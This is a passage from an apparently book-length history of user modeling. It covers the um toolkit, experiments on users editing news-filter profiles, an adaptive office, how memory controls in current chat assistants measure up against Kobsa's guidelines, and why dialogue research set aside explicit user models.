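Judy Kay, at the University of Sydney, took the fourth guideline further than most in a toolkit called um. According to Kobsa, um was much simpler than the other general-purpose systems. It kept each user model in structured text files, sorted into directories by subject. Each entry named something the user might know and listed the evidence for and against. The evidence came from six kinds of source, including stereotypes, and um graded these sources by reliability.

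Suppose a program that teaches people to use a text editor has an entry on whether a user knows the undo command. It might contain the following:

| Evidence that she knows it | Evidence that she doesn't |
|---|---|
| She said so when she started | She asked for help with it yesterday |
| She used it twice last week | Most beginners don't know it |

Grundy would have combined all this into one value and one rating. um left the evidence as it was, and each program that read the entry drew its own conclusion. A coach deciding what to teach next might give most weight to yesterday's request for help. A program that words error messages might take the user at her word and leave out the explanation. um therefore didn't have to choose one consistent user model for every purpose, as UMT did with the cyclist. But whoever writes those programs has the difficult job of interpreting the evidence, and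 two programs may treat the same user in contradictory ways.

um's user models belonged to the people they described, who could read them and change them. Kobsa notes that um tolerated the possibility that users might "sabotage" their own models. A student who marks every command as known will get no more lessons, but she is the one who loses by it. The arrangement would work less well if a teacher used the same model to set grades, because the student would then gain from false entries and other people would bear the cost. Sabotage can also be a reasonable defense. If a system has no off switch, someone who doesn't want it to know their interests can at least give it wrong ones.

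*The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* (Kay, 1994) describes two quite different uses of um, a movie advisor and a set of coaching programs for a text editor. Both had tools for viewing the user model, which helped users make sure it was correct. Experiments with the coaching programs suggested that the user model was associated with more learning, but this result doesn't separate the benefit of opening the model to students from the benefit of the coaching built on it.

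Kay's later systems are called scrutable, meaning that users can see the assumptions in a system's model of them, the reasons for those assumptions, and how to change them. In ERCIM's *Human Computer Interaction*, Kay describes a method called accretion, which lets the interface explain an assumption by its sources and how the system interprets them. Her group also worked on displays that give users an overview of a large model, which is one answer to Kobsa's worry about volume. Other projects applied the idea to a hypertext, a teaching strategy and programs that help people manage documents, so that users could examine both the model and how the application used it.

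### When editing makes a profile worse

The designers of these systems assumed that people who can see a mistake will fix it. Two research groups tested this on news filters, which choose articles using a profile of the reader's interests, and both got discouraging results.

Annika Waern published the first of these studies in full in 2004. According to Hearst's summary in *Personalization in Search* (2009), automatic training worked better when users had set up an initial profile themselves, but their edits after training did not improve the filter. *Can readers understand their profiles?*, an earlier conference paper on this work by Rudström and Waern, adds that the advantage of the initial profile lasted even after training. It also reports that users' ratings of profiles did not correlate with how well those profiles filtered the news. People who can't tell a good profile from a bad one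 are unlikely to improve it on purpose.

Waern found that users' changes could improve a bad or incomplete profile but typically harmed a good one. Random edits would produce some of this pattern too, because they can hardly improve an excellent profile. The finding about ratings is therefore more informative.

Users in Waern's study saw the effect of an edit only when the next batch of news arrived. In *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007) thought that immediate feedback would let people learn from their mistakes. Their program, YourNews, built a profile from the 100 most heavily weighted words in the articles a user had read, and displayed each word in a type size based on its weight. Users could click a word to remove it, click again to restore it, and type in words of their own. The program reordered the news immediately after every change.

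Ten graduate students played the part of information analysts. Each wrote up two subjects, school security after a series of shootings and food contamination after an outbreak of E. coli. For one subject they could see and edit the profile, and for the other the program hid it. They worked in two sessions, with news from two dates, and saved the articles that belonged in a report to a superior. The table compares the two versions. Precision is the share of the chosen articles that were relevant, and recall is the share of about nine main events per subject that the reports covered. The last three rows are average ratings out of 5, where Ahn and colleagues treat a higher number as better:

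| | Hidden profile | Editable profile |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the reports | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Recall, food contamination | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Recall, school security | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Confidence in the system | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Enough control | 2.90 | 3.25 |
| Positive experience overall | 3.40 | 3.90 |

The program's own recommendations got worse as well. With the hidden profile, more than 90% of the articles at the top of the list in the second session were relevant, compared with about 71% of the top 20, averaged over the ten students, with the editable one. The students still trusted both versions equally and tended to prefer the editable one, though none of the differences in their ratings was statistically significant.

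Students who changed more words tended to get worse recommendations. On school security, the two who changed nothing had scores of 0.94 and 1.00, while the one who made 16 changes had 0.30. Across all five students who edited that profile, each change was associated with a loss of about 4 percentage points, but the loss is only about 2 points without the student who made 16 changes. The link was weak on food contamination. Ahn and colleagues also estimate that removing a word did about four times as much harm as adding one, but the same student made 15 of the 29 removals in the whole experiment.

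Poor recommendations may also have led to the edits, since people who get them have more reason to make changes. Many students complained that the list kept showing them news they already knew, and some may have removed words to push it down. This could work as intended and still lower the score, because a relevant article counted as relevant however often it came back. That can't be the whole explanation, though. The students' reports covered fewer events when they could edit, so editing didn't help them with the task.

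Hearst suggests that students might have done better with a more transparent kind of profile, because the effects of weighting words are hard to predict. Someone who removes "spinach" to see fewer articles about spinach may also lose the best coverage of the outbreak. Immediate feedback doesn't help much if the new list looks as plausible as the old one.

People can do better when they know what they want and have only a few words to consider. Ahn and colleagues cite an experiment by Koenemann and Belkin in which a search program suggested extra words for a query. Participants performed 15% better when they could see these words and choose among them. They were adjusting one search whose purpose they knew, while the YourNews students were adjusting a statistical summary of everything they had read.

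Users of an assistant with memory are usually the best judges of whether an entry like "User is vegetarian" is true, and they don't need to understand statistics to delete it if it isn't. They are much less able to predict how the entry will affect later answers. Editing is therefore likely to make a memory more accurate, but the news experiments give no reason to expect that users can tune an assistant's behavior by adding and removing entries. The experiments do support asking users for a few interests at the start. Rich expected such questions to get poor answers, but Waern's readers evidently knew enough about their own interests to help the filter.

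Education may be a special case. According to Ahn and colleagues, open user models are relatively popular in educational systems and have shown several benefits there. A student who sees that the program rates her understanding of fractions as weak learns what to study next, even if she never changes the entry. By contrast, a news reader gains little from learning that a program has given "spinach" a high weight.

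### A fan that explains itself

*Exploring Issues of User Model Transparency and Proactive Behaviour* (2005), by Cheverst, Byun and colleagues, describes the adaptive office whose messages eventually moved to a separate small screen. The system recorded a room's temperature, humidity, noise and light, and how the occupant used devices such as the fan. From these records it learned rules, such as turning on the fan when the air is hot and humid. The researchers chose a learning method based on decision trees partly because it produces rules that a person can read.

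When the system suggested turning the fan off, the user could press a button to see the rule behind the suggestion. From there they could look at the records that had produced the rule, or tell the system never to use that rule again. They could also write their own rules. Each rule had a confidence rating, and users could set the level below which the system should do nothing. This gave users something like Grundy's justifications and control over something like Horvitz's threshold.

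Only four people used the system in their offices, for about a month, and all of them were among its developers. The researchers also gave a questionnaire to 30 people, but 26 of them knew the system only from a description and screenshots. Their answers are evidence of what people expect to want:

- More than 90% wanted to be able to control the system, and 75% wanted it to ask before acting.
- 69% wanted to be able to switch between being asked and letting it act alone.
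- 17% liked the idea of starting the system and forgetting about it.
- 69% found a rule clear when it was written as a sentence, 59% when it was drawn as a tree, and 10% when it appeared in a table of conditions.

Over 60% of participants would let such a system learn their habits at home, but only 13% would at work. One participant questioned the need for so much insight, writing that the user of a washing machine doesn't care how it decides when to shut off the water but would like to know that it can handle half a load. Participants who knew more about computers tended to want more control, so a control panel that its developers like may suit other people less.

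### Do people use the controls?

People use such controls less than one might expect from the questionnaire. Hearst cites a study of the web portal MyYahoo in which a majority of active users never customized their pages. In another study, only 3 of 18 Google engineers used the company's service for alerts on topics of interest. The others who gave a reason said that writing alerts took too much effort or that the results weren't good enough to justify writing more. If few of Google's own engineers used such a service, developers of AI assistants can't count on many people visiting a page of memory settings.

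Explanations have the same problem. In the 2005 talk *User Modeling Meets Usability Goals*, Jameson describes a guide that directed people around a shopping mall. Five people tried a version that explained its directions. They generally liked the idea, but most said they had too little time to read the explanations and preferred to follow the directions blindly. Jameson predicts that with experience they would learn when an explanation is worth checking, for example when they are tempted to ignore the advice.

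Another system recommended talks at a conference. One version updated its recommendations automatically, and another waited for the user to press a button. Automatic updating saved effort and kept the list current, but a user who wanted to follow up two recommendations might lose the second after opening the first. Eighteen students disagreed widely about which version they would use. After a redesign removed some of the drawbacks of automatic updating, a group of 28 students leaned more toward it, but large differences remained. Jameson concludes that no single solution suits every user all the time.

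Students who saw why this system had recommended a talk did somewhat better on questions about how it worked, such as whether it considered the pages they had opened. In the YourNews experiment, students said that the keywords behind a particular article were more useful to them than the full profile. Most people who answered the office questionnaire wanted to see the system's records only occasionally, on request. These findings favor a short explanation next to the answer over a long list on a settings page.

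### Reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy

In the news experiments, an edit counts as harmful if it makes the recommendations less relevant. By that measure, a user who deletes a true entry about a miscarriage or a former partner has damaged the model. But the user may have wanted the assistant to know less, even if its answers became slightly worse, and a precision score doesn't measure that preference.

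Consent is another reason, and the main one behind Kobsa's first guideline. Someone who agrees to be modeled can reasonably expect to find out later what the model contains. Jameson points out that users may also know something the system doesn't and need a way to act on it. Cheverst and colleagues mention an experimental house whose designers cited evidence that a lack of control over one's life can damage health. The house therefore turned on a tiny light to suggest that someone open the windows, rather than opening them itself.

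However, people don't always put control first. Cheverst and colleagues also cite a study by Barkhuus and Dey, in which mobile phone users were willing to give up control of future services if the benefit was large enough. Control is also harmful when it makes people trust a system more than its performance justifies. The YourNews students trusted the editable version as much as the other, even though the editable one gave clearly worse recommendations.

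So the results of Waern and of Ahn and colleagues do little to justify hiding a memory from the user, but they are a good argument against leaving quality control to users. A company that saves a doubtful inference because the user can always delete it is relying on people to visit a page that most may never open, and to recognize which entries cause bad answers.

### The guidelines and today's assistants

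ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer controls that few of the early systems had. The table sets them against the eight guidelines:

| Guideline | In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini |
|---|---|
| Tell users they are being modeled | All three have public help pages on memory. Gemini uses data from other Google products once the user connects them. |
| Warn of mistakes | Google gives the example of the parent whom Gemini takes for a golfer. |
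| Warn of other interests | OpenAI labels ads in ChatGPT and discloses that past chats can help to select them. |
| Let users inspect and change the model | All three have pages for viewing, editing and deleting. ChatGPT's summary may omit details it can still use. |
| Let users switch it off | All three allow this, and also offer temporary or "incognito" chats that don't add to memory. |
| Be cautious about long-term characteristics | Claude by default stores nothing on health, religion or politics. |
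| Don't judge users' goals | The memory controls don't address this. |
| Publish research | Google has published a paper on the design of Personal Intelligence. |

Users get less notice than the first row suggests, because a help page reaches people who already suspect there is something to look up. ChatGPT had created 96% of the saved memories in Dash and colleagues' sample on its own initiative, so most users were probably not thinking about memory when it created an entry. The figure also suggests that few people manage their saved memories by talking to the assistant, although the help pages invite them to.

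Free text has solved half of the problem that Kobsa saw in the fourth guideline, because an entry like "User likes Nirvana" needs no translation from modal logic. The amount of material is still a problem. The 65 users in Dash and colleagues' study had about 32 saved entries each, which anyone could read in a few minutes. But ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, files and email, and its summary is readable because it leaves things out. A user who finds nothing about their health in the summary can't conclude that ChatGPT has no information about it.

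None of the eight guidelines covers provenance, the record of where a belief came from, although it was central to um. The sources that ChatGPT shows below some answers fit what the YourNews students and the respondents to the office questionnaire favored. They help explain an answer, but they don't show where the beliefs behind it came from. A user who sees that ChatGPT drew on "prefers quiet restaurants" may still want to know whether they once said so or the system guessed it from one booking, which um's lists of evidence would have shown.

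### What deletion has to remove

Grundy and um stored a fact about the user in one place, but an assistant may store the same fact in several. If a user mentions that they are getting divorced, the remark is in the transcript and in a memory entry, and a memory profile may describe the user as going through a difficult time at home. The assistant may also have inferred that they need a smaller apartment. If the user deletes only the memory entry, the transcript, the profile description and the inference remain.

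Users can easily misjudge what deleting a conversation removes. When OpenAI introduced memory in 2024, deleting a conversation did not delete the memories ChatGPT had saved from it, so users had to delete those separately. Someone who deletes a painful conversation would probably expect the facts in it to be deleted too.

UMT recorded dependencies to handle this situation. After the user withdrew the information about the divorce, UMT would also have withdrawn the need for a smaller apartment, unless something else supported it, such as a remark about high rent. A free-text memory profile has no record of dependencies, which is also why Liu's system had to withhold whole summaries.

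A simpler way to clean a summary is for the system to write a new one from the remaining conversations. This takes more computing than deleting a sentence, but it requires no record of what depended on what. It works only if the system starts from scratch. If it revises the old summary instead, "going through a difficult time at home" may survive every revision, since nothing in the remaining conversations contradicts it. The same is true of memories that influenced other memories, as Dash and colleagues suspect happens in ChatGPT.

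A company or an outside researcher could check deletion with invented users. Posing as one of these users, a tester would mention a distinctive fact, such as a divorce, wait until the assistant had written its summary, delete the fact with the controls that users have, and then test what remains. The tester should ask for help with a budget or a holiday as well as asking "Am I getting divorced?", because models often handle direct questions about a belief better than ordinary requests that depend on it, as they did in STALE. The answers should then be compared with those for a user who never mentioned a divorce. Another model could try to guess the deleted fact from each set of answers, as the guesser did in Huang and colleagues' experiment with the hotel booking. If it guesses the divorce more often from the answers to the first user, the assistant is still using some of the deleted information.

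An assistant also needs to know whether the user wants a fact corrected or deleted. If a user says "I'm not getting divorced after all," the assistant should update the fact but may keep the history. If the user says "Forget about the divorce," the assistant should delete the fact. Saving "User doesn't want to discuss their divorce" would still keep a record of it. A user may prefer such an entry because it stops the subject from coming up again, but they should be able to choose.

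### What the off switch leaves on

Kobsa doubted that a system could always work without its user model. Working without stored memories, at least, has turned out to be easy. Many of the experiments on memory ran the same language models with and without stored information about the user, and the models answered coherently in both cases. Users who turn memory off do lose some useful personalization.

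Kobsa's doubt still applies to what a language model infers during a conversation, such as the estimates of race and gender that Neplenbroek and colleagues detected. These estimates are gone when the conversation ends, but until then they can shape the answers, even if the user has switched memory off or is using a temporary chat. The user can't find them on a settings page, and asking the model about them helps little.

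A product could in principle use probes like those in that study to show users such estimates as they form. Yida Chen and colleagues built such a display in 2024, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. Next to the chat window, it showed a Llama 2 model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users could change these estimates and see how the answers changed. People who tried it valued seeing the estimates and felt more in control.

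Such a display comes close to what Kay wanted from a scrutable system, but it can't show why the model inferred what it did. It also covers only the attributes for which someone has trained a probe, so a model's guess about a user's health or religion would stay hidden unless the designers had thought to look for it. If a younger user sees "age: over 65", the model may have guessed wrong or the probe may have misread the model, and the user can't tell which.

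Neplenbroek and colleagues had more success correcting a model's estimate to match a user's stated identity than making the model treat that identity as unknown. A woman whom the model takes for a man could therefore correct it fairly reliably, but someone who wants the model to assume nothing about their gender has no dependable way to get that.

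## Why dialogue researchers stopped building explicit user models

Dialogue researchers had largely given up detailed user models well before the first neural chatbots. *A review and synthesis of user modelling in intelligent systems* (Kok, 1991) described user modeling as a rapidly expanding field, with more papers every year. Ten years later, *Natural Language Processing and User Modeling* (Zukerman and Litman) reported that research on user modeling in dialogue had "dramatically dropped off". Programs that worked out users' plans and corrected their misconceptions had mostly disappeared. The newer dialogue systems were often shallower but more robust, and a growing number used speech.

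Other fields were meanwhile taking user modeling up, so any explanation has to account for what was different about dialogue.

### Written by hand

Cost is the best-documented reason. In 1993, Kobsa noted that user modeling components were often expensive and that developers essentially had to build each one from scratch. Recognizing users' plans was especially laborious. A program could compare a user's actions with a library of plans, but its designers had to write down every plan and every acceptable variation in advance. Or it could construct plans from a list of possible actions, each with its conditions and effects, but this often produced far too many candidates. Users made both methods harder by interrupting a plan, for example to answer an email.

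Hand-written knowledge could work well when the task was narrow. PROUST, a program from the mid-1980s, looked for mistakes in beginners' programs. Its designers gave it a description of each exercise and a database of the good and bad plans students tend to use. Kok reports that in a test on about 300 student programs for two exercises, PROUST fully analyzed more than 70% of the programs and correctly identified 95% of the bugs in those. But PROUST had a description of what every student was supposed to be doing, which a system that answers questions from the public lacks.

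To reduce the work, Robert Kass and David Chin each wrote a set of rules for learning about users that was meant to apply in any domain. Under one rule, the system infers that a user who has mentioned three examples of a concept also knows the concept. According to Zukerman and Litman, the two sets overlapped very little, which suggests that both were far from complete.

Reusable tools didn't solve the problem either. Kobsa's 2001 review, *Generic User Modeling Systems*, reports that nobody ever used GUMS with an application. BGP-MS seems to have been the only tool of this kind used outside its home institution, but he found few reports of extensive use. The designers had mostly relied on intuition and their own experience to decide what a general tool should contain.

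Cost can't fully explain why dialogue researchers stopped building explicit user models. Tutoring programs were also expensive to write, yet by 2000 about 150 schools in 14 American states were using mathematics tutors from Carnegie Mellon University that modeled what students knew. Tutoring researchers could test whether students learned more, but dialogue researchers had no comparable results.

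### Little evidence that it helped

Rich had tested whether Grundy's model improved its suggestions, but few other researchers ran such tests. Zukerman and Litman write that most early dialogue systems worked on only a few hand-crafted examples, and that nobody seriously evaluated whether their adaptations were useful. Many researchers built just one part of a system. Someone writing a program to plan explanations, for example, might assume that another component would supply the user model. The program could show how an explanation for a beginner should differ from one for an expert, but it couldn't hold a conversation.

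By 1993, Kobsa could list several encouraging studies. One text editor adapted its help menus to the user's latest error, which improved performance and reduced mistakes. A hypertext system that took account of the user's goal cut search time, and another that adapted its text to the user's expertise improved comprehension and speed. None of these was a dialogue system. A researcher can time people using an editor for an hour, but can hardly do that with a dialogue system that fails outside its prepared examples.

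Zukerman and Litman wanted evaluations to test both whether the user model is accurate and whether the system performs measurably better because of it. One result doesn't establish the other. Gemini was right that its user liked coffee shops but still planned a poor trip to Australia. Some of Grundy's success may have come from better descriptions of the books.

The early models may have been useful even though they weren't evaluated. But as researchers began to expect measurements, the designers of elaborate user models had few results to compare with those from simpler systems that real people could use.

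### The burden of language

In 1993, Kobsa welcomed a "liberation from the burden of natural-language analysis". He thought language was a rich source of information about a person, but he called the conversations that earlier techniques had relied on "fictional". Clicks, commands and retrieved documents reveal less, but a program can record them without interpreting a sentence. He predicted that the first commercial systems would probably not use natural language, and this soon turned out to be true on the web.

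Many of the researchers who stayed with dialogue turned to speech. A model of a caller's beliefs is of little use to a telephone system that mishears half of what the caller says. Detecting the repeated errors helps more. Diane Litman and Shimei Pan built a train timetable system that adapted to such errors. When it inferred that recognition had been poor for some time, it took more control of the conversation and asked focused questions. It might ask which city the caller was leaving from instead of "How can I help?" In an experiment with users, it outperformed a version that didn't adapt.

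This was a much thinner user model than Grundy's. But it contained a decision property, in Sparck Jones's terms, because the caller's recognition rate affected which question the system should ask next. The designers could also test the model, and they used machine learning to produce the rule for detecting trouble instead of writing it by hand.

### Managing without an accurate model

Some researchers argued that a system could do well without knowing much about its user. Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris proposed in 1992 that it should instead respond well when users say an explanation hasn't worked. Their program planned each explanation from a set of goals, so it could use those goals to interpret even a vague follow-up question. It still consulted a user model, but made only limited attempts to update it.

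This is a strong argument when the user can fix a bad answer by asking one more question, because an accurate user model then saves only that question. It also applies well to today's chat assistants, which handle vague follow-ups far better than any program did in 1992. But it depends on users noticing that something is wrong. Someone who sees only running socks may not ask for other kinds, and someone wrongly reassured about a quarrel has little reason to object.

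A better-known argument came from tutoring, in John Self's 1988 paper *Bypassing the intractable problem of student modelling*. According to Webb, Pazzani and Billsus, in *Machine Learning for User Modeling*, people have often repeated the phrase about an intractable problem without paying much attention to the detail. Self used "clearly intractable" specifically for the search for thought processes that could explain a student's answers, even on a fairly simple task. Such a search can grow quickly. If there are 30 possible misconceptions and a student may have any combination of them, there are 2³⁰ possible combinations, or more than a billion.

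Self advised designers to limit student modeling, though he didn't conclude that it was impossible. He recommended having students supply the information a system needs instead of relying on guesses, and not diagnosing problems that the system can't treat. Sparck Jones recommended similar restraint a year later.

Webb and colleagues describe a lull in research on machine learning for user modeling between 1988 and 1994. They are tempted to date its start to Self's paper, but don't blame him for it. His paper is an even less likely cause of the decline in dialogue research, because Kok still saw rapid growth three years later. Student modeling, Self's actual subject, also survived.

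In 2001, Gerhard Fischer made a broader case, contrasting systems that try to emulate human conversation with systems that complement people by using the ways in which computers differ from them. SwiftFile, an email program that Webb and colleagues describe, is a modest example of the second kind. It predicts where the user will want to file a message and displays the three most likely folders. Since the user can still file the message anywhere, the program can be useful without being very accurate.

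### Shops, news and schools

Much of the work moved to the web. In his 2001 review, Kobsa counted around 50 tools for web personalization that companies were advertising, though he doubted that all of them were actually available. One of the leading products, Group Lens, predicted customers' interests from ratings, page visits and purchases, using a method called collaborative filtering. In a simple version, the prediction is an average of other people's ratings, weighted by how similar their past choices are to the user's:

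predicted rating = sum of (similarity × rating) / sum of similarities

Suppose two readers have rated *The Crying of Lot 49*, the novel that appealed to John Greene. One has a similarity to Greene of 0.9 and gave the book 5, and the other has a similarity of 0.3 and gave it 1. Collaborative filtering predicts that Greene would rate it (0.9 × 5 + 0.3 × 1) / (0.9 + 0.3), or 4. Grundy averaged in much the same way, but it used stereotypes instead of other readers. With collaborative filtering, nobody has to write stereotypes, and the system doesn't have to guess whether Greene is religious.

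Kobsa thought this suited choices such as music, clothes and restaurants, which depend on taste and are hard to predict by reasoning step by step. But he noted that commercial systems often went straight from observed behavior to a recommendation without recording the interest that might explain it, which made the information hard to use for any other purpose. It was also harder to correct. Greene could tell Grundy that he wasn't interested in the relationship of man to God, but a table of similarities contains no statement about his interests that he could reject.

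The academic tools also didn't meet shops' need for systems that adapted during a customer's first short visit and kept working under heavy traffic. Large web portals were receiving millions of visits a day, and Webb and colleagues suggested that a recommender with 78% accuracy might be preferable to one with 80% if it needed much less computing time. Working out every consistent model of a user, as UMT did, would have been far too slow at that scale.

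Some of the early problems recurred when researchers built user models for the web. One was that what a system has to predict changes over time, which machine learning researchers called concept drift. In 1999, Daniel Billsus and Michael Pazzani built a news filter that handled this with two models of the reader, one based on recent reading and the other on a longer period. The filter used the long-term model only when the recent one couldn't make a confident prediction. Billsus and Pazzani also assumed that a piece of news is interesting only once, so they designed the filter to avoid showing it again.

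Tutoring research kept explicit models but gave students more control over them. Kay's *Learner Control* explains that early designers wanted to build a clever teacher, which students were likely to find hard to understand. By 2001, more systems were displaying the student's estimated progress on each skill, and Kay expected future ones to let learners choose among several teaching programs. Some systems also offered simulated classmates. In one, students could choose a slow, hesitant companion that made mistakes, and some preferred it to a more competent one.

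### When "user model" came to mean a simulated user

In the 1990s, several dialogue researchers also simulated people, but they did it to test designs without recruiting anyone. They had two programs talk to each other. Ishizaki, Crocker and Mellish used this method to study route-finding dialogues and found that letting both sides take the lead sometimes made the dialogue slightly more efficient on easy problems, but less efficient on difficult ones.

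Statistical methods created a much greater need for simulated users. With reinforcement learning, a dialogue system tries out different actions and learns which ones lead to successful conversations. It may need many thousands of conversations to learn this, and few real callers would put up with its early mistakes. In 1997, Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a simple statistical substitute for the caller, which they called a user model. It chose what to say using probabilities of the form:

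P(user's next action | system's last action)

If the system asks for a departure city, for instance, the simulated user might name a city 70% of the time, name a city and a date 20% of the time, and say something irrelevant the remaining 10% of the time. This simulated user could ask to leave from Boston and a moment later ask to leave from Denver. Schatzmann and colleagues fixed this in 2007 by giving each simulated user a goal and an agenda of things still to say.

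In this literature, a "user model" is therefore a stand-in for the user, built to train or test a system, rather than a store of assumptions about the person the system is talking to. Someone who searches later dialogue research for the term will find many such models and could easily mistake them for a continuation of the early work.

Some user modeling continued under another name. Statistical dialogue systems kept a "belief state", a set of probabilities for what the user wants. Suppose that after a caller names a city, the system assigns a 60% probability to Austin and 40% to Boston. The caller repeats the name, and this time the sound is 70% likely if they said Boston and 30% likely if they said Austin. The probability of Boston rises to (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3), or about 61%.

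A belief state fits Wahlster's definition of a user model because it holds explicit assumptions about the user that affect the dialogue. It also handles uncertainty more rigorously than Grundy's ratings did. But it usually covered only the current task and was discarded when the call ended. Dialogue researchers had kept modeling the user's immediate goals, which a system needs in order to answer, but had stopped modeling the person over the longer term.

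### Personas and long-term memory

In the late 2010s, researchers building neural chatbots began using descriptions of people again, at first mostly to describe the chatbot itself. A model trained on conversations among thousands of people had no consistent identity, so its replies might give one city as its home and a different city a few turns later. In 2016, Jiwei Li and colleagues gave a neural model a numerical representation of each speaker to make its answers more consistent.

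PersonaChat, a collection of conversations that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, described people in ordinary language. The researchers gave each paid participant a profile, about five sentences of self-description covering things like a job, pets and hobbies, and asked them to chat in character and get to know each other. Models trained on these conversations could take a profile as part of their input. The profiles resemble today's memory entries, and like them have no field for a source or a confidence rating. They didn't need one, because the people they described were invented, which made the profiles true by definition.

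Later projects applied the format to what speakers revealed over several conversations. In 2021, Xu, Szlam and Weston collected chats in which paid participants played assigned characters over several sessions and acted as if hours or days had passed between sessions. Models that retrieved or summarized the earlier chats did better than models that saw only the most recent text. But a stored sentence about a real person can become false, so the problem of stale memory returned. In 2022, Bae and colleagues built a chatbot that compared new information with each stored sentence and decided whether to keep, replace or delete that sentence or add a new one.

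The order of events suggests that explicit user models returned to dialogue because they had become easy to build. Language models could read and write sentences about anyone, so designers no longer had to define a set of attributes or write rules for each domain.

### Forgotten, or dropped for good reasons?

Calling all this abandonment overstates it, because many of the early ideas were still in use around 2001, though often outside dialogue:

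| Early idea | Where it was around 2001 |
|---|---|
| Stereotypes | Web servers that sorted visitors into groups |
| Lasting and temporary interests | News filters with long-term and short-term models |
| Separate records of the system's and the user's beliefs | Research programs that generated arguments |
| Models of what a person knows | Tutoring programs in schools |
| Showing users the model | Tutors that displayed a student's skills |
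| The user's present goal | Dialogue systems that estimated probabilities |
| Reason maintenance | Little used, even in research |

The last row best supports the claim that researchers dropped an idea for good reasons. In his 2001 review, Kobsa wrote that complex reasoning about users had become redundant by the mid-1990s, as applications moved to areas with simpler needs. An online bookshop loses little when it makes a poor suggestion, and the customer's next purchase helps to correct it. The shop doesn't need to trace which assumption was wrong or what else depended on it. Stereotypes survived because they need few resources and work quickly for new visitors. Kok had already concluded in 1991 that simple stereotypes were enough for most applications, with tutoring and information retrieval among the exceptions.

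The case for forgetting depends on what happened when the needs changed again. An assistant that remembers someone's health and family for years and acts on those memories is much more like the systems of the 1980s than like a bookshop. Yet the memories Dash and colleagues collected from ChatGPT mostly lacked the justifications Grundy recorded in 1979. Sun and colleagues' 2026 proposal to label each stored item by its origin resembles Rich's ranking of evidence.

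Similar proposals can arise even when nobody has forgotten the earlier work, since people who face the same problem often find the same solution. The simplest explanation is that dialogue researchers had good reasons to stop in the 1990s, and that when language models removed some of those reasons, the new designs came from chatbots and search rather than the old user models. Counting references to Rich, Kobsa, Kay and Sparck Jones in recent papers on assistant memory would show how many of today's researchers have come across the early work, but not how many use it, because a paper can cite Grundy in its introduction and still describe a system that stores "User likes Nirvana" with no record of where that came from.
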